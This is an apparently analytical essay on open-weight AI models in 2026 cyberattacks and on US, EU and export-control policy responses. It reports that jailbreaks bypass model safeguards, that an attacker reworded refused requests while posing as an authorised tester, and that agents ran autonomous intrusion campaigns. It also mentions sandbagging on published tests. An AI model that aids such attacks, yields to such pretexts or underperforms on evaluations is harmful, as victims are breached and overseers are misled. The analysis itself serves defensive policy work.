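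Providers that receive the requests do not necessarily act on them. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe spending more than $100,000, mostly on API access, to get GLM-5.3 to attack the Firefox browser in an offline test environment. They presented the work as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards, including Z.ai's, stopped them. A provider may have noticed and decided that the work was harmless, but nothing visible would have slowed a real attacker who told the same story.

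The models' refusals were also a weak obstacle. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but none of ten exploit-building tasks that didn't state one. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's attack scenarios. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. An attacker may therefore not need to alter the weights.

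### When old weaknesses are enough

According to Dream, the attackers in the Taiwan operation needed only familiar security flaws, such as predictable passwords. An attacker who can succeed that way gains little from a model that can also break V8.

Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argues that most criminals are in this position. They want money for as little work as possible, and flaws that are years old still give them plenty of victims. Sanabria had seen attackers use AI to improve phishing messages, clone websites and carry out parts of attacks, but had seen little sign that using it to discover new flaws was becoming normal. Sanabria was writing in September 2026, a month after GLM-5.3 came out, so these observations are weak evidence of what attackers will do with the newest models.

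Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds most attackers back, so a model that is fairly good at many tasks could change their work more than one that is excellent at finding software flaws. One person could supervise a team of agents as they break into networks, keep their access and spread. Saxe thinks GLM-5.2 is already good enough for this, and that being able to run it privately makes it more useful to criminals than a stronger model that a provider monitors. The hardware it needs weakens this last point for small operators, but not for well-funded ones.

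The weaker models are also cheaper to use. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt at "The Last Ones" costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. One Opus attempt therefore costs as much as about 70 V4-Pro attempts. V4-Pro does not get as far, but an attacker who doesn't need a particular victim can try another when an attempt fails.

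An attacker who can choose among hundreds of organisations needs a much less reliable model than one who has to get into a particular ministry. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in one attempt out of ten. If it succeeded at that rate against similar networks, and each attempt were independent, it would have about a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of taking over at least one of ten networks. This estimate is rough, because real networks differ and failed attempts can alert defenders who share warnings.

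### Where a few months matter

The lag matters most for flaws that defenders don't know about, because nobody can patch those in advance. When a closed model can find such flaws before open-weight models can, its developer can give defenders a head start. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A lag of four to seven months gives software makers and users that long to fix the flaws and install the fixes.

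Developers of open-source software often publish a fix before the updated program reaches users, and attackers can read the fix to work out what was wrong. Ament and colleagues tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this "patch gap" in Firefox, using only information that was public when each version came out. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each attack produced a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything. Once the researchers had built the test environment, each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. They allowed 48 hours per attack, and the fastest took 12.

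Memory explains some of Irregular's results but not this one, because Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, before Mozilla released any of the six Firefox versions. The fixes alone were also not enough for the attacks on the most recent versions, which needed a second, unpublished flaw to get around Firefox's other protections. The researchers reported that flaw to Mozilla, which repaired it in the version released on 27 October. An attacker may therefore need both a known flaw and an unknown one, so the two are less separate than the argument about old weaknesses implies.

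The same model failed against Chrome after the researchers spent about another $100,000. They do not consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger model might succeed. Moonshot was due to publish the weights of one possible stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in early November. Even so, the contrast suggests that in autumn 2026 a well-protected target could still withstand the best open-weight model the researchers had.

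### One operator, DeepSeek and Hermes

The clearest case of an open-weight model being used in a real attack comes from Unit 42, which published its findings on 30 July, according to UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*. The operator was a Chinese speaker in Zhuhai, in southern China, who identifies online as a security researcher. This person controlled a Hermes agent through the messaging service Telegram and tried to attack more than 460 targets across all the material Unit 42 recovered.

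The agent exposed the operation when the operator asked it to start a file server. It shared the entire home directory, including the settings and logs that identified the model, where a more careful person would have shared a single folder. The operator had been careful in other ways, deleting exploit files after use.

The operator used DeepSeek's own API instead of self-hosting the model, so DeepSeek could have refused the agent's requests or closed the account. Unit 42 reports that OpenAI did both on its own service, but does not mention DeepSeek doing either.

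The best-documented autonomous session took place on 7 May. The agent began with a published flaw in a tool for building AI applications. It found 84 installations online, one of which ran a vulnerable version, but that installation's settings blocked the attack. The agent then compared ten families of software by how many organisations used them, looked for recently published exploits and chose a popular program for automating office tasks. A search engine for internet-connected systems listed about 647,000 installations of it worldwide, including some 25,000 in China.

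The agent sampled about 100 of the Chinese installations and probed roughly 40. Three ran vulnerable versions. One had the kind of web forms the exploit needed, but they required a login. The agent scanned more than 50 further systems and found no form that worked without a login, and the record ends there. Unit 42 estimates that the agent did hundreds of hours of analysis in minutes. That seems too high, since an ordinary script can quickly check the versions of 40 systems. It was more impressive that the agent chose a new target after a failure, though this did not lead to a break-in.

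According to UT Austin's account, the operator sent a single instruction and did not intervene again, but the operator may have sent others that are missing from the files.

In the attacks that worked, the operator chose the targets and ran conventional scanning and attack programs by hand. The operator took data from three organisations through a flaw in a remote-access product, ran commands on 11 servers that hosted data-analysis software, and attacked a Malaysian government body for several days. AI may have helped with this work too. The operator had given OpenAI's coding tool full access to the folders for developing exploits, and Unit 42 thinks the overlap with the successful campaigns is notable, but it found no chat logs showing what the tool did.

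Unit 42 suggests that the operator settled on DeepSeek because its safeguards were weaker than those of the American models, which is consistent with OpenAI's refusals. Convenience could also have mattered, since users in China can reach DeepSeek directly, while the operator used an intermediary for Claude and OpenAI's models. The operator also set up the Chinese models Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax but barely used them.

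### Other attacks, and how investigators identified the models

The table compares this case with the Taiwan attack and three other operations that involved agents. "Unknown" means investigators have not publicly identified the model.

| Operation | Framework | Model | Evidence for the model | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taiwan's government, July 2026 | Hermes Agent and OpenClaw | Unknown | None published | By Dream's account, 85 accounts and at least 2,564 personnel records |
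| Operator in Zhuhai, May 2026 | Hermes Agent | DeepSeek, through its own API | Settings and session logs on an exposed server | No break-ins by the agent; data from three organisations taken by hand |
| Central Asian governments | Hermes Agent | Mainly DeepSeek | The operator's exposed server | Espionage |
| Thailand's Ministry of Finance, July 2026 | Hermes Agent | Unknown | None published | An intrusion that Hermes largely carried out |
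| Government bodies and financial companies, June 2026 | Claude Code, among other tools | Claude and a DeepSeek model | Logs on 13 servers in Hong Kong | Source code taken from victims |

In every row that names a model, the evidence came from the operator's own machines, so the table cannot show what more careful attackers use. A DeepSeek model appears three times, but the Zhuhai case is the only one where the settings establish how the attacker accessed it.

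TeamT5, the Taiwanese security company, looked at groups instead of single operations. It reported in August 2026 that hackers affiliated with the Chinese state had more than doubled the volume of their attacks with the help of DeepSeek and other open models. This is the strongest claim that such models have already changed what state hackers do, but the increase is hard to interpret. TeamT5 can count only the attacks it sees from outside the groups, so the count could have risen because the company got better at detecting attacks. Successful break-ins may not have increased as much as attempts. The groups might also have become more active for political reasons at the same time as they adopted the new tools.

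The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that combined automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to models, according to CyberScoop. Resold access is often to a closed model, so the agency was not attributing the rise to open models alone. It said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but used no new methods, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

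The Zhuhai session supports that judgement on a small scale, because a login requirement and a restrictive setting stopped the agent. The Taiwan attackers' reliance on predictable passwords also supports it. However, the agency could judge only the attacks it had seen, and an agent's persistence makes ordinary mistakes more dangerous. A human attacker who checks once a month may miss an old system that an organisation leaves unpatched for a week, but an agent can check every hour.

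## The August 2026 dispute over open-weight models in Washington

On 4 August 2026, eight days before Dream published its account of the Taiwan attack, the White House showed AI companies its plan for testing the most capable models before release. The plan exempted open-weight models, and people were still arguing about this when news of the attack broke. Many reports blamed "open-source models", although nobody had identified the model used.

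### The June executive order

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a system for testing new models. They had to develop classified tests of hacking ability and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, makes the final decision on that threshold.

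The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for working with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model. The government and the developer choose those partners together, and early access is meant to help the partners protect critical infrastructure. The public may wait longer than 30 days, because that period ends when the partners get the model.

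The order covers models based on their hacking ability, whether they are open-weight or closed. It does not authorise mandatory licensing for developing or publishing AI models. The framework later exempted open-weight models.

### Why the framework left out open-weight models

According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework defined a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define either condition. The framework also stated that it did not restrict open models after their release. Officials encouraged companies to submit models for review when they were nearly ready for the public. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments with limited staff access and detailed logs of who used them.

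The White House declined to comment, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), so the reasons for the exemption are partly guesswork. One may have been that open models were less capable. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) note in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that open models did not yet match the best American closed ones. The article also describes an administration trying to limit security risks without regulating so heavily that the country loses the technology race to China.

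Competition may have been another reason for the exemption. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), thought the administration was more afraid of "a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese models. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggested that the administration wanted more American open models. Nvidia, a chipmaker and leading American developer of open-weight models, had an interest in the exemption. Its staff attended the 4 August meetings, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump the week before, but these meetings do not show that Nvidia influenced the decision.

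The exemption was tentative from the start. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials told the companies on 4 August that they were considering adding open-weight models to the framework. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua based on American coverage, also said that exempt models might face review later if their abilities increased sharply.

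### The rest of August

Critics quickly objected that the exemption could help China. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that it could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". The concern makes sense if closed American models must wait for a government review while Chinese open models go straight to customers. But testing American open-weight models too would make more American developers wait without removing that advantage.

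Dream published its findings on 12 August. The next day, as MODA confirmed the attack, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to bring open-weight models into the framework once they reached frontier-level ability. Officials could have done this without dropping the promise about released models, since the tests take place before release.

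Officials had raised the change with companies eight days before Dream's disclosure, so the timing alone does not show that the attack on Taiwan influenced the officials.

On 20 August, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on a new White House strategy naming 15 areas of technology in which the United States intends to lead. AI and autonomy is one of them, with 12 subfields, but the 24-page document mentions neither open weights nor open-source software development. The omission did not affect who would face testing, because the strategy sets priorities for American technology. It is also weak evidence that the White House had lost interest in open models, because the strategy describes its lists as incomplete and the office that wrote it was still due to produce a separate plan for AI.

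### What the framework covers now

The framework's secrecy drew criticism from the left and the right. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported on 4 August that only selected companies would know the details. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the tests, but none to hide how the programme works. A developer could use published tests to train a model to do badly on them, whereas publishing the rules would mainly let developers know what to expect.

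Smaller developers also complained about unequal access to the White House's AI review framework. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) relays critics' warnings that the government might be quietly deciding who got a head start. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of its preview. This mattered less while their models were exempt, but if the White House extended the framework to those models, their developers would face rules that only their larger competitors had seen.

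CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had finalised the framework in August but still not published it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said in mid-October that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers. The public therefore cannot tell whether the White House made the change that WIRED reported.

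Whether the framework is voluntary in practice is also disputed. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". The order does not require testing, but Xinhua reported that some people in the industry thought it risky to release a model without the government's review. If companies feel they cannot refuse, including open-weight models would pressure their developers to take part rather than just invite them to.

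### The House report on Chinese models

Two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, had been investigating American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models since April. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) shows that the work was already under way on 31 July, before Dream's disclosure. They published their findings on 20 November. According to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), they examined where the models came from, how developers had trained them, and whether America's open-weight strategy offered companies a good alternative.

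In the report (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026), the chairmen compare Chinese models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later paid for a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen think models will be harder to remove, because companies can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products.

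Their comparison is about Americans becoming dependent on Chinese technology, while the Taiwan attack raises the problem of what attackers can do with AI. A company that stopped using a Chinese model would remove one risk from its own systems, but an attacker could still use that model against it.

The chairmen also discuss attackers. They cite Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 and write that people can strip the safeguards from such a model for "a few thousand dollars in compute". They reject the assumption that Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Their position is compatible with the testers' estimates of four to seven months. The think tank CNAS (2026) had argued in June that governments should judge Chinese systems by what they can do as well as by how far behind they are.

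The report's 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive critical infrastructure, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). The chairmen also want an "AI bill of materials", which would list the models inside a product. The longest part of their recommendations, and the most relevant to an attack like the one on Taiwan, covers sharing information about threats and strengthening defences. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

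### Did anyone in Washington cite Taiwan?

Nothing public shows an American official or lawmaker citing the July attack as a reason to change the rules on open-weight models. The House chairmen's "early warning" is from South Korea, where an attacker breached several large banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to press accounts the chairmen cite, the attacker used a Chinese-made, open-source AI tool for security testing, powered by a DeepSeek model. That case supports their argument better than Taiwan's would because it links a Chinese model to the attack, though the link doesn't show that the attacker self-hosted the model.

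In September, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse) described lawmakers who were worried about developers losing control of their own models. The resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had been the main motive for one Senate bill. In November, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote to the Director of National Intelligence to ask for a national effort against AI-enabled attacks, citing intrusions in Japan among their examples (Greig and Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*).

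Representative Michael McCaul called Taiwan "ill-prepared" for cyber conflict at a war game in July, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026). He was talking about a possible war, and the attack had not yet become public.

The attack may still have had some influence. The House investigation included classified briefings, and the White House discussed its framework with companies in private. Officials may have talked about Taiwan in either setting.

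### How the European Union treats open-weight models

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, exempts developers of some open-weight models from some of its requirements. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to document how they built and tested a model, both for regulators and for companies that use it in their products. A developer that publishes the weights and certain technical information under a free and open-source licence can skip most of that documentation, but it must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

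This exemption does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when a developer uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model. Whether or not it publishes the weights, the developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model for serious dangers, reduce them, and report serious incidents. The American framework, as officials described it on 4 August, exempted open-weight models, however capable.

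A threshold based on computing power is easy to state but can miss dangerous models. In Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, Michelle De Mooy points out that developers can plan their training to stay below such a limit, and that more efficient methods let them achieve more with the same computing power. Further training can also make a model more capable without using much more computing power. The American tests avoid this problem by measuring hacking ability directly, but outsiders cannot check where the threshold is.

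The EU's rules also apply to Chinese developers that offer their models in Europe. Some may not qualify for the open-source exemption. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, a licence does not count as open-source if it requires large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. The House chairmen report that some new Chinese licences include this requirement.

However, the Act relies on developers to test their own models and does not give officials 30 days to examine a model before release. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but this would not remove copies people had already downloaded.

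### Four arguments about open weights

De Mooy wants reviewers to consider how a developer plans to release a model, including whether it will publish the weights. The argument for this is that publishing weights is hard to undo. On this view, the White House exempted the models for which testing before release matters most.

But the best open-weight models in August 2026 were Chinese. Testing a weaker American model would have done little to limit what attackers could use, since they could already download a stronger Chinese one. The test would matter more if an American developer were about to publish a model better than any other open one. The change WIRED reported would address that situation, because it would apply only to models with frontier-level ability. If the framework is voluntary in practice as well as in name, a developer could still decline the test or ignore the result.

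Others defend open weights for their benefits. Williams (2026) warns in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that America has bet on its most advanced models and could lose ground to cheaper, open ones. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who told Smalley that China uses state money and low prices to kill competition, also wants the United States to compete seriously in this market. Open weights also help researchers. They let CAISI download GLM-5.2 and test it on its own machines, and they let Hossain and colleagues alter 21 models to see whether their safeguards survived. With closed models, both would have needed the developers' cooperation.

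Open models can also help defenders. Wei (2026), in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, argues from the Hugging Face break-in that closed models are not inherently safer. Hosted models' safeguards at first blocked Hugging Face's forensic work, and a victim in the middle of an attack may have no time to apply for an exception. The title's "stopped" may be too strong, because Hugging Face's own statement was about this forensic work.

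These are good reasons not to ban open-weight models but weaker reasons not to test them. A developer could submit a model for 30 days and then publish it, so researchers and defenders would still get the weights. Small developers might reply that a month's delay and a high-security environment would be harder on them than on OpenAI or Google, which is difficult to judge while the rules are secret. The competition argument has a different weakness, because even if a good American model won customers from Chinese developers, attackers could keep using whichever model worked best.

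Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that a voluntary agreement with American companies was "never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen. Chinese developers have little reason to submit a model to American intelligence officials before release. The United States can still test a published model without the developer's cooperation, as CAISI has done. Defenders can use the results to prepare, but the tests come too late to stop publication. Washington can also set rules for American companies that host or use Chinese models, but those rules would not bind an attacker who runs the weights abroad.

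In June, Tom Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that governments cannot keep dangerous hacking abilities from attackers by restricting closed models, because open-weight models are catching up. He thinks governments should prepare for everyone being able to run a model as capable as Mythos on a desktop computer, and should focus on securing their systems.

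His main example is a hacker in Ethiopia who broke into at least 14 companies with help from two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker claimed to be doing authorised security tests. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request as a breach of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the hacker reworded the request and got help.

This example shows that safeguards on closed models can fail. It is weaker evidence that an open-weight model would have worked as well for the hacker. Uren thinks a locally run Qwen model could have done the same work, but the hacker did not try one. The BOSSAI operator did switch to local models, which were less effective.

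The bigger problem for Uren's conclusion is that even a temporary delay can be useful, as when defenders used their early access to Mythos Preview to look for flaws. Whether that makes the restrictions worthwhile depends on how quickly organisations install the fixes. Those that haven't done so by the time open-weight models catch up gain much less.

### Applying the arguments to the Taiwan attack

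The attackers' agents were active from 1 to 4 July, a month before the White House showed companies its framework, so no model they used could have been tested under it. The attack is therefore not evidence that the tests failed or that the exemption did harm.

The framework also would not have covered Hermes or OpenClaw, because it applies only to AI models. Even if the tests included open-weight models, they would still not cover open-source agent software.

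The table shows how far the attack would support each argument if investigators identified the model.

| Argument | If the model was open-weight | If the model was closed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Officials should test open-weight models before release because publication is hard to undo | Some support, especially if the attackers self-hosted it; an American test would have reached only an American model | No direct support |
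| Open-weight models are worth defending for competition, research and defence | The benefits remain, but the attack shows a cost | The attack shows no cost of publishing weights |
| American rules cannot reach Chinese weights | Support if the model was Chinese; none if it was American | No direct support |
| Open-weight models make limits on closed ones pointless | Support, because the attackers managed without a closed model | Weaker, because the attackers still chose a closed one |
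| Governments should secure their own systems | Support | Support |

If the attackers reached the model through a hosting company, that company could have cut them off, so the attack would be weaker evidence of the danger of publishing weights that can't be recalled, even if the model was open-weight.

If the attackers used a Chinese open-weight model, the attack would complicate the argument for the White House to end the exemption. It would show why publishing a capable model can be dangerous, but also why a voluntary American test might not have helped. Testing could have made a difference only if the attackers had used an American open-weight model that was capable enough to be covered and was released after the tests began. The results would also have had to lead the developer to delay publication or change the model.

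If the model was closed, testing before release might not have prevented the attack either. Officials could have measured the model's hacking ability and given defenders early access, but the operators got past its safeguards by claiming to be authorised testers. A provider needs to recognise that kind of misuse after release. A test might have prompted the developer to improve its monitoring, though the order does not require this.

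One of Uren's caveats, written on 26 June, was that attackers could not simply ask an open-weight model to carry out a completely automated campaign. The Taiwan operation began five days later. If the attackers used an open-weight model, such models were closer to being able to do this than he thought. But the operators did not simply ask a model to carry out the attack, because they had also built software to plan and coordinate it.

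His advice to strengthen defences and the House chairmen's call to share threat information both apply whichever model the attackers used. The agents exploited predictable passwords and an office portal that gave access to other systems, and Taiwan could have fixed both without knowing anything about the model.

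## Controls that do not depend on the model's developer

An attacker with an open-weight model still needs computers to run it, software that turns its output into action, and a target they can break into. Hosting companies, server owners, download sites, framework makers and the target could hinder the attacker without help from the model's developer. They differ greatly in how much of an attack they can see.

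### Companies that host open-weight models

A company that hosts an open-weight model can see as much of its users' activity as the developer of a closed model can, and it can screen requests and ban accounts in the same way.

Many people use open-weight models through such companies. According to an article in Lawfare, Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter grew from less than 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. These figures exclude self-hosted use, but they show that many customers would rather pay for access than run the hardware themselves. The operator in Zhuhai also used a hosted model, through DeepSeek's API.

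Little public evidence shows how carefully hosting companies check their customers. The most informative case is the Firefox experiment, in which no provider stopped Ament and colleagues from getting GLM-5.3 to attack the browser. They were honest researchers, but a provider would have had to find out who they were to know that.

An identification rule would require hosting companies to verify customers' identities before selling access. This would make bans harder to get around, though it would not detect attacks. Suppose a company takes six hours to spot and ban an attacking account. A four-day operation would then use up 16 accounts, which is only a nuisance if opening each one takes just an email address. Under the rule, the attacker would have to steal or buy 16 different identities that pass verification.

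Legitimate customers would have to hand over documents, and some students and hobbyists would give up. The rule could exempt small purchases, but an exemption generous enough for most hobbyists would also cover many attackers. AISI estimates that a full attempt at taking over its simulated company network costs less than $50 with either GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Checks are also hard to add quickly. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) reports that the company could not verify nationality at scale, so the order shut the models down worldwide. Verifying an account holder's identity is easier than verifying every user's nationality, but a small hosting company would have fewer staff to do it.

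A rule that covered most large hosting companies would push attackers towards less convenient options. Attackers banned by one company could still take the same model to another, perhaps in a country without the rule. They could also use stolen keys, go through resellers or host the model themselves. The rule would matter most for attackers without good hardware of their own.

The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* argues that the American debate overstates the long-term importance of controlling chips and neglects cloud services, APIs, identity systems and monitoring. The argument is persuasive for hosted models, where a company can connect a harmful request to a customer, but less so for self-hosted ones, where the only outside company involved may be the one renting out the server.

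### Companies that supply computing power

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that some open-weight models need specialised hardware, while others can run on a personal device. Rules for computing suppliers would therefore affect people who run the strongest models but miss those who run small ones at home. The BOSSAI operator's local models were short of computing power, so access to rented servers can meaningfully expand what an attacker can do.

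A company that rents out chips knows who is paying, which chips they rent and how much data moves in and out. It does not normally inspect what its customers are running, and many businesses would leave if it did. The load on the chips also reveals little about misuse, because planning a break-in produces much the same load as answering customers' questions.

Suppliers can act on complaints, but a complaint may not lead them to the machine running the model. The victim sees the computer that sends the scans and login attempts, which runs the agent framework. The model may be on another server that only exchanges text with the framework. Shutting down the framework's computer interrupts the attack, but the operator can reinstall the framework elsewhere and connect it to the same model.

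A supplier could also verify the identity of anyone renting powerful chips. A rule covering only very large orders, such as those for training a leading model, would miss an attacker who needs one server for eight agents. A lower threshold would catch more attackers but also burden universities and small companies. An attacker could still rent abroad, break into someone else's cloud account or buy a machine.

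### Sites that distribute weights

A site such as Hugging Face can record which account or network address downloads a model, but it cannot track what happens to the copy afterwards. Its main means of control is refusing to host a model.

Removal could start with models that people have altered to stop them refusing requests. This would make casual misuse harder, but a determined attacker could still alter the original model in minutes or lie to it. It would also inconvenience researchers who study tampering and people who are tired of having harmless questions refused.

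Removing an original model would affect far more people, including companies that have built products on it, and would achieve little once copies were in circulation. A site could hold back a new model for a few weeks while defenders prepared, but the developer could publish it somewhere else and would have a commercial reason to do so. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) argues that Chinese companies give their weights away to sell the services around them. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, eleven days after announcing the model.

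A private site can choose what to carry, but a government that required a license to publish weights could face a constitutional challenge in the United States. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

The Chinese government may have more influence over future releases than any download site, because the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. It has not said that it will restrict them. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that in July Xi Jinping called for both open source and "security and controllability", and concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two. Restrictions would limit which new models attackers could get, but would not affect the copies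 they already had.

### Makers of agent frameworks

Nous Research and the OpenClaw project normally don't see what their users do, because the software runs on the user's machine. They could make their programs require a person's approval for risky actions, which helps users who don't want an agent to delete files or send money by mistake. But the person running the software can turn this step off. Even without that setting, the program's open-source licence would let anyone remove the step from the code.

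Most safety measures for these programs protect the user from the agent. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Cybersecurity Monthly Report (March 2026)* (2026) set out five safeguards for people who use agents. That month the Taipei Times (2026) reported that China had restricted OpenClaw in government agencies and companies, and that Nvidia was launching NemoClaw to add privacy and security controls. None of these measures protects other people from a user who wants the agent to break into their systems.

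Makers could still avoid helping attackers unnecessarily. For example, Nous Research could stop including Hermes's optional module for getting past a model's safeguards. People who want an assistant would lose little. Security testers and attackers would have to get such a tool elsewhere, though attackers could keep using copies they already had.

### Export controls and published weights

The June order to Anthropic was an export control, a rule that requires a licence to send a product or technology abroad or give a foreigner access to it. The order covered the models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and applied to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) starts from this case. Khawam is a lawyer who, according to Just Security's author page, spent more than a decade at the State Department,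 where his work included advising on export controls. He argues that developers lose control of a model once its weights are public, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right "chokepoints".

An export licence requirement works only if someone can withhold the item. The developer of a closed model can refuse a customer's next request, but once a model's weights are published, anyone with a copy can pass it on, and the developer may never learn who has received it. American export rules are even weaker against a model that a Chinese company publishes in China, because its release may not involve an American exporter.

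The controls that Washington has used or considered suggest that a chokepoint might exist where a company can still refuse to supply something. The June order covered access to a closed model. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* describes controls on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and, more recently, remote cloud computing, through which foreigners can use powerful chips without importing them. wired-gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes the proposed Chip Security Act, which would make companies verify that AI chips stay in authorised locations.

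Chips are easier to control than files. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, observes that controls on software and data have historically been far less effective than controls on physical goods. But knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal what it is being used for, and an attacker could rent one in a permitted location. Chip controls are better suited to slowing the development of future models than to stopping someone from running an existing one.

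Even that slower effect is disputed. The Lawfare article calls chip controls "a cautionary tale" because the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of restrictions. But it might have narrowed faster without them. An analysis in Just Security concludes that export controls can gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI, partly because open-weight releases spread innovation so widely. That time is useful to defenders if they fix flaws before a stronger open-weight model arrives.

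The United States also introduced a rule to control the export of model weights. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, the government moved to rescind it in May 2025, and current open-weight models exceed the capabilities it was meant to restrict.

The June order lasted nearly three weeks. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) takes the order's reversal as a sign that such a restriction is hard to sustain while people can get comparable capabilities elsewhere. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days after the order, but that model was much weaker at hacking than even the earlier Mythos Preview. The government lifted the order after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards, so officials may also have lifted it because they got safeguards they wanted.

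If the operators behind the Taiwan attack used a closed American model, a licence requirement could in principle have restricted their access, provided the company could identify them. If they self-hosted a Chinese model, an American order about the model itself would have had no effect, but controls on chips or rented computing might have made their work harder.

### The weaknesses in Taiwan

The target had the most direct means of stopping the attack. According to Lagonsin, the reported break-ins relied on five known kinds of weakness and no undisclosed software flaw. For each weakness, the table adds details from SecureWorld and the usual defence.

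| Weakness | What the agents gained | Ordinary defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer interfaces left exposed on live systems | A signed-in session without a login | Remove testing tools before a system goes live, and keep checking for any that remain |
| A service that accepted unsigned login tokens | A way to pass off forged tokens as real ones | Reject every token without a valid signature |
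| An open staff directory | User records, without needing an account | Require a login, and limit what each account can read |
| Predictable passwords based on staff numbers | Access to 85 accounts | Use random passwords, limit repeated guesses and add a second check at login |
| Single sign-on without a second check | Access to an internal system with 84 of those accounts | Ask for further proof of identity before opening sensitive systems |

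A system issues a login token after someone signs in, so that they don't have to enter a password on every page. The token's signature shows that it is genuine. A service that accepts unsigned tokens reads the user's identity from the token without checking whether the token is real.

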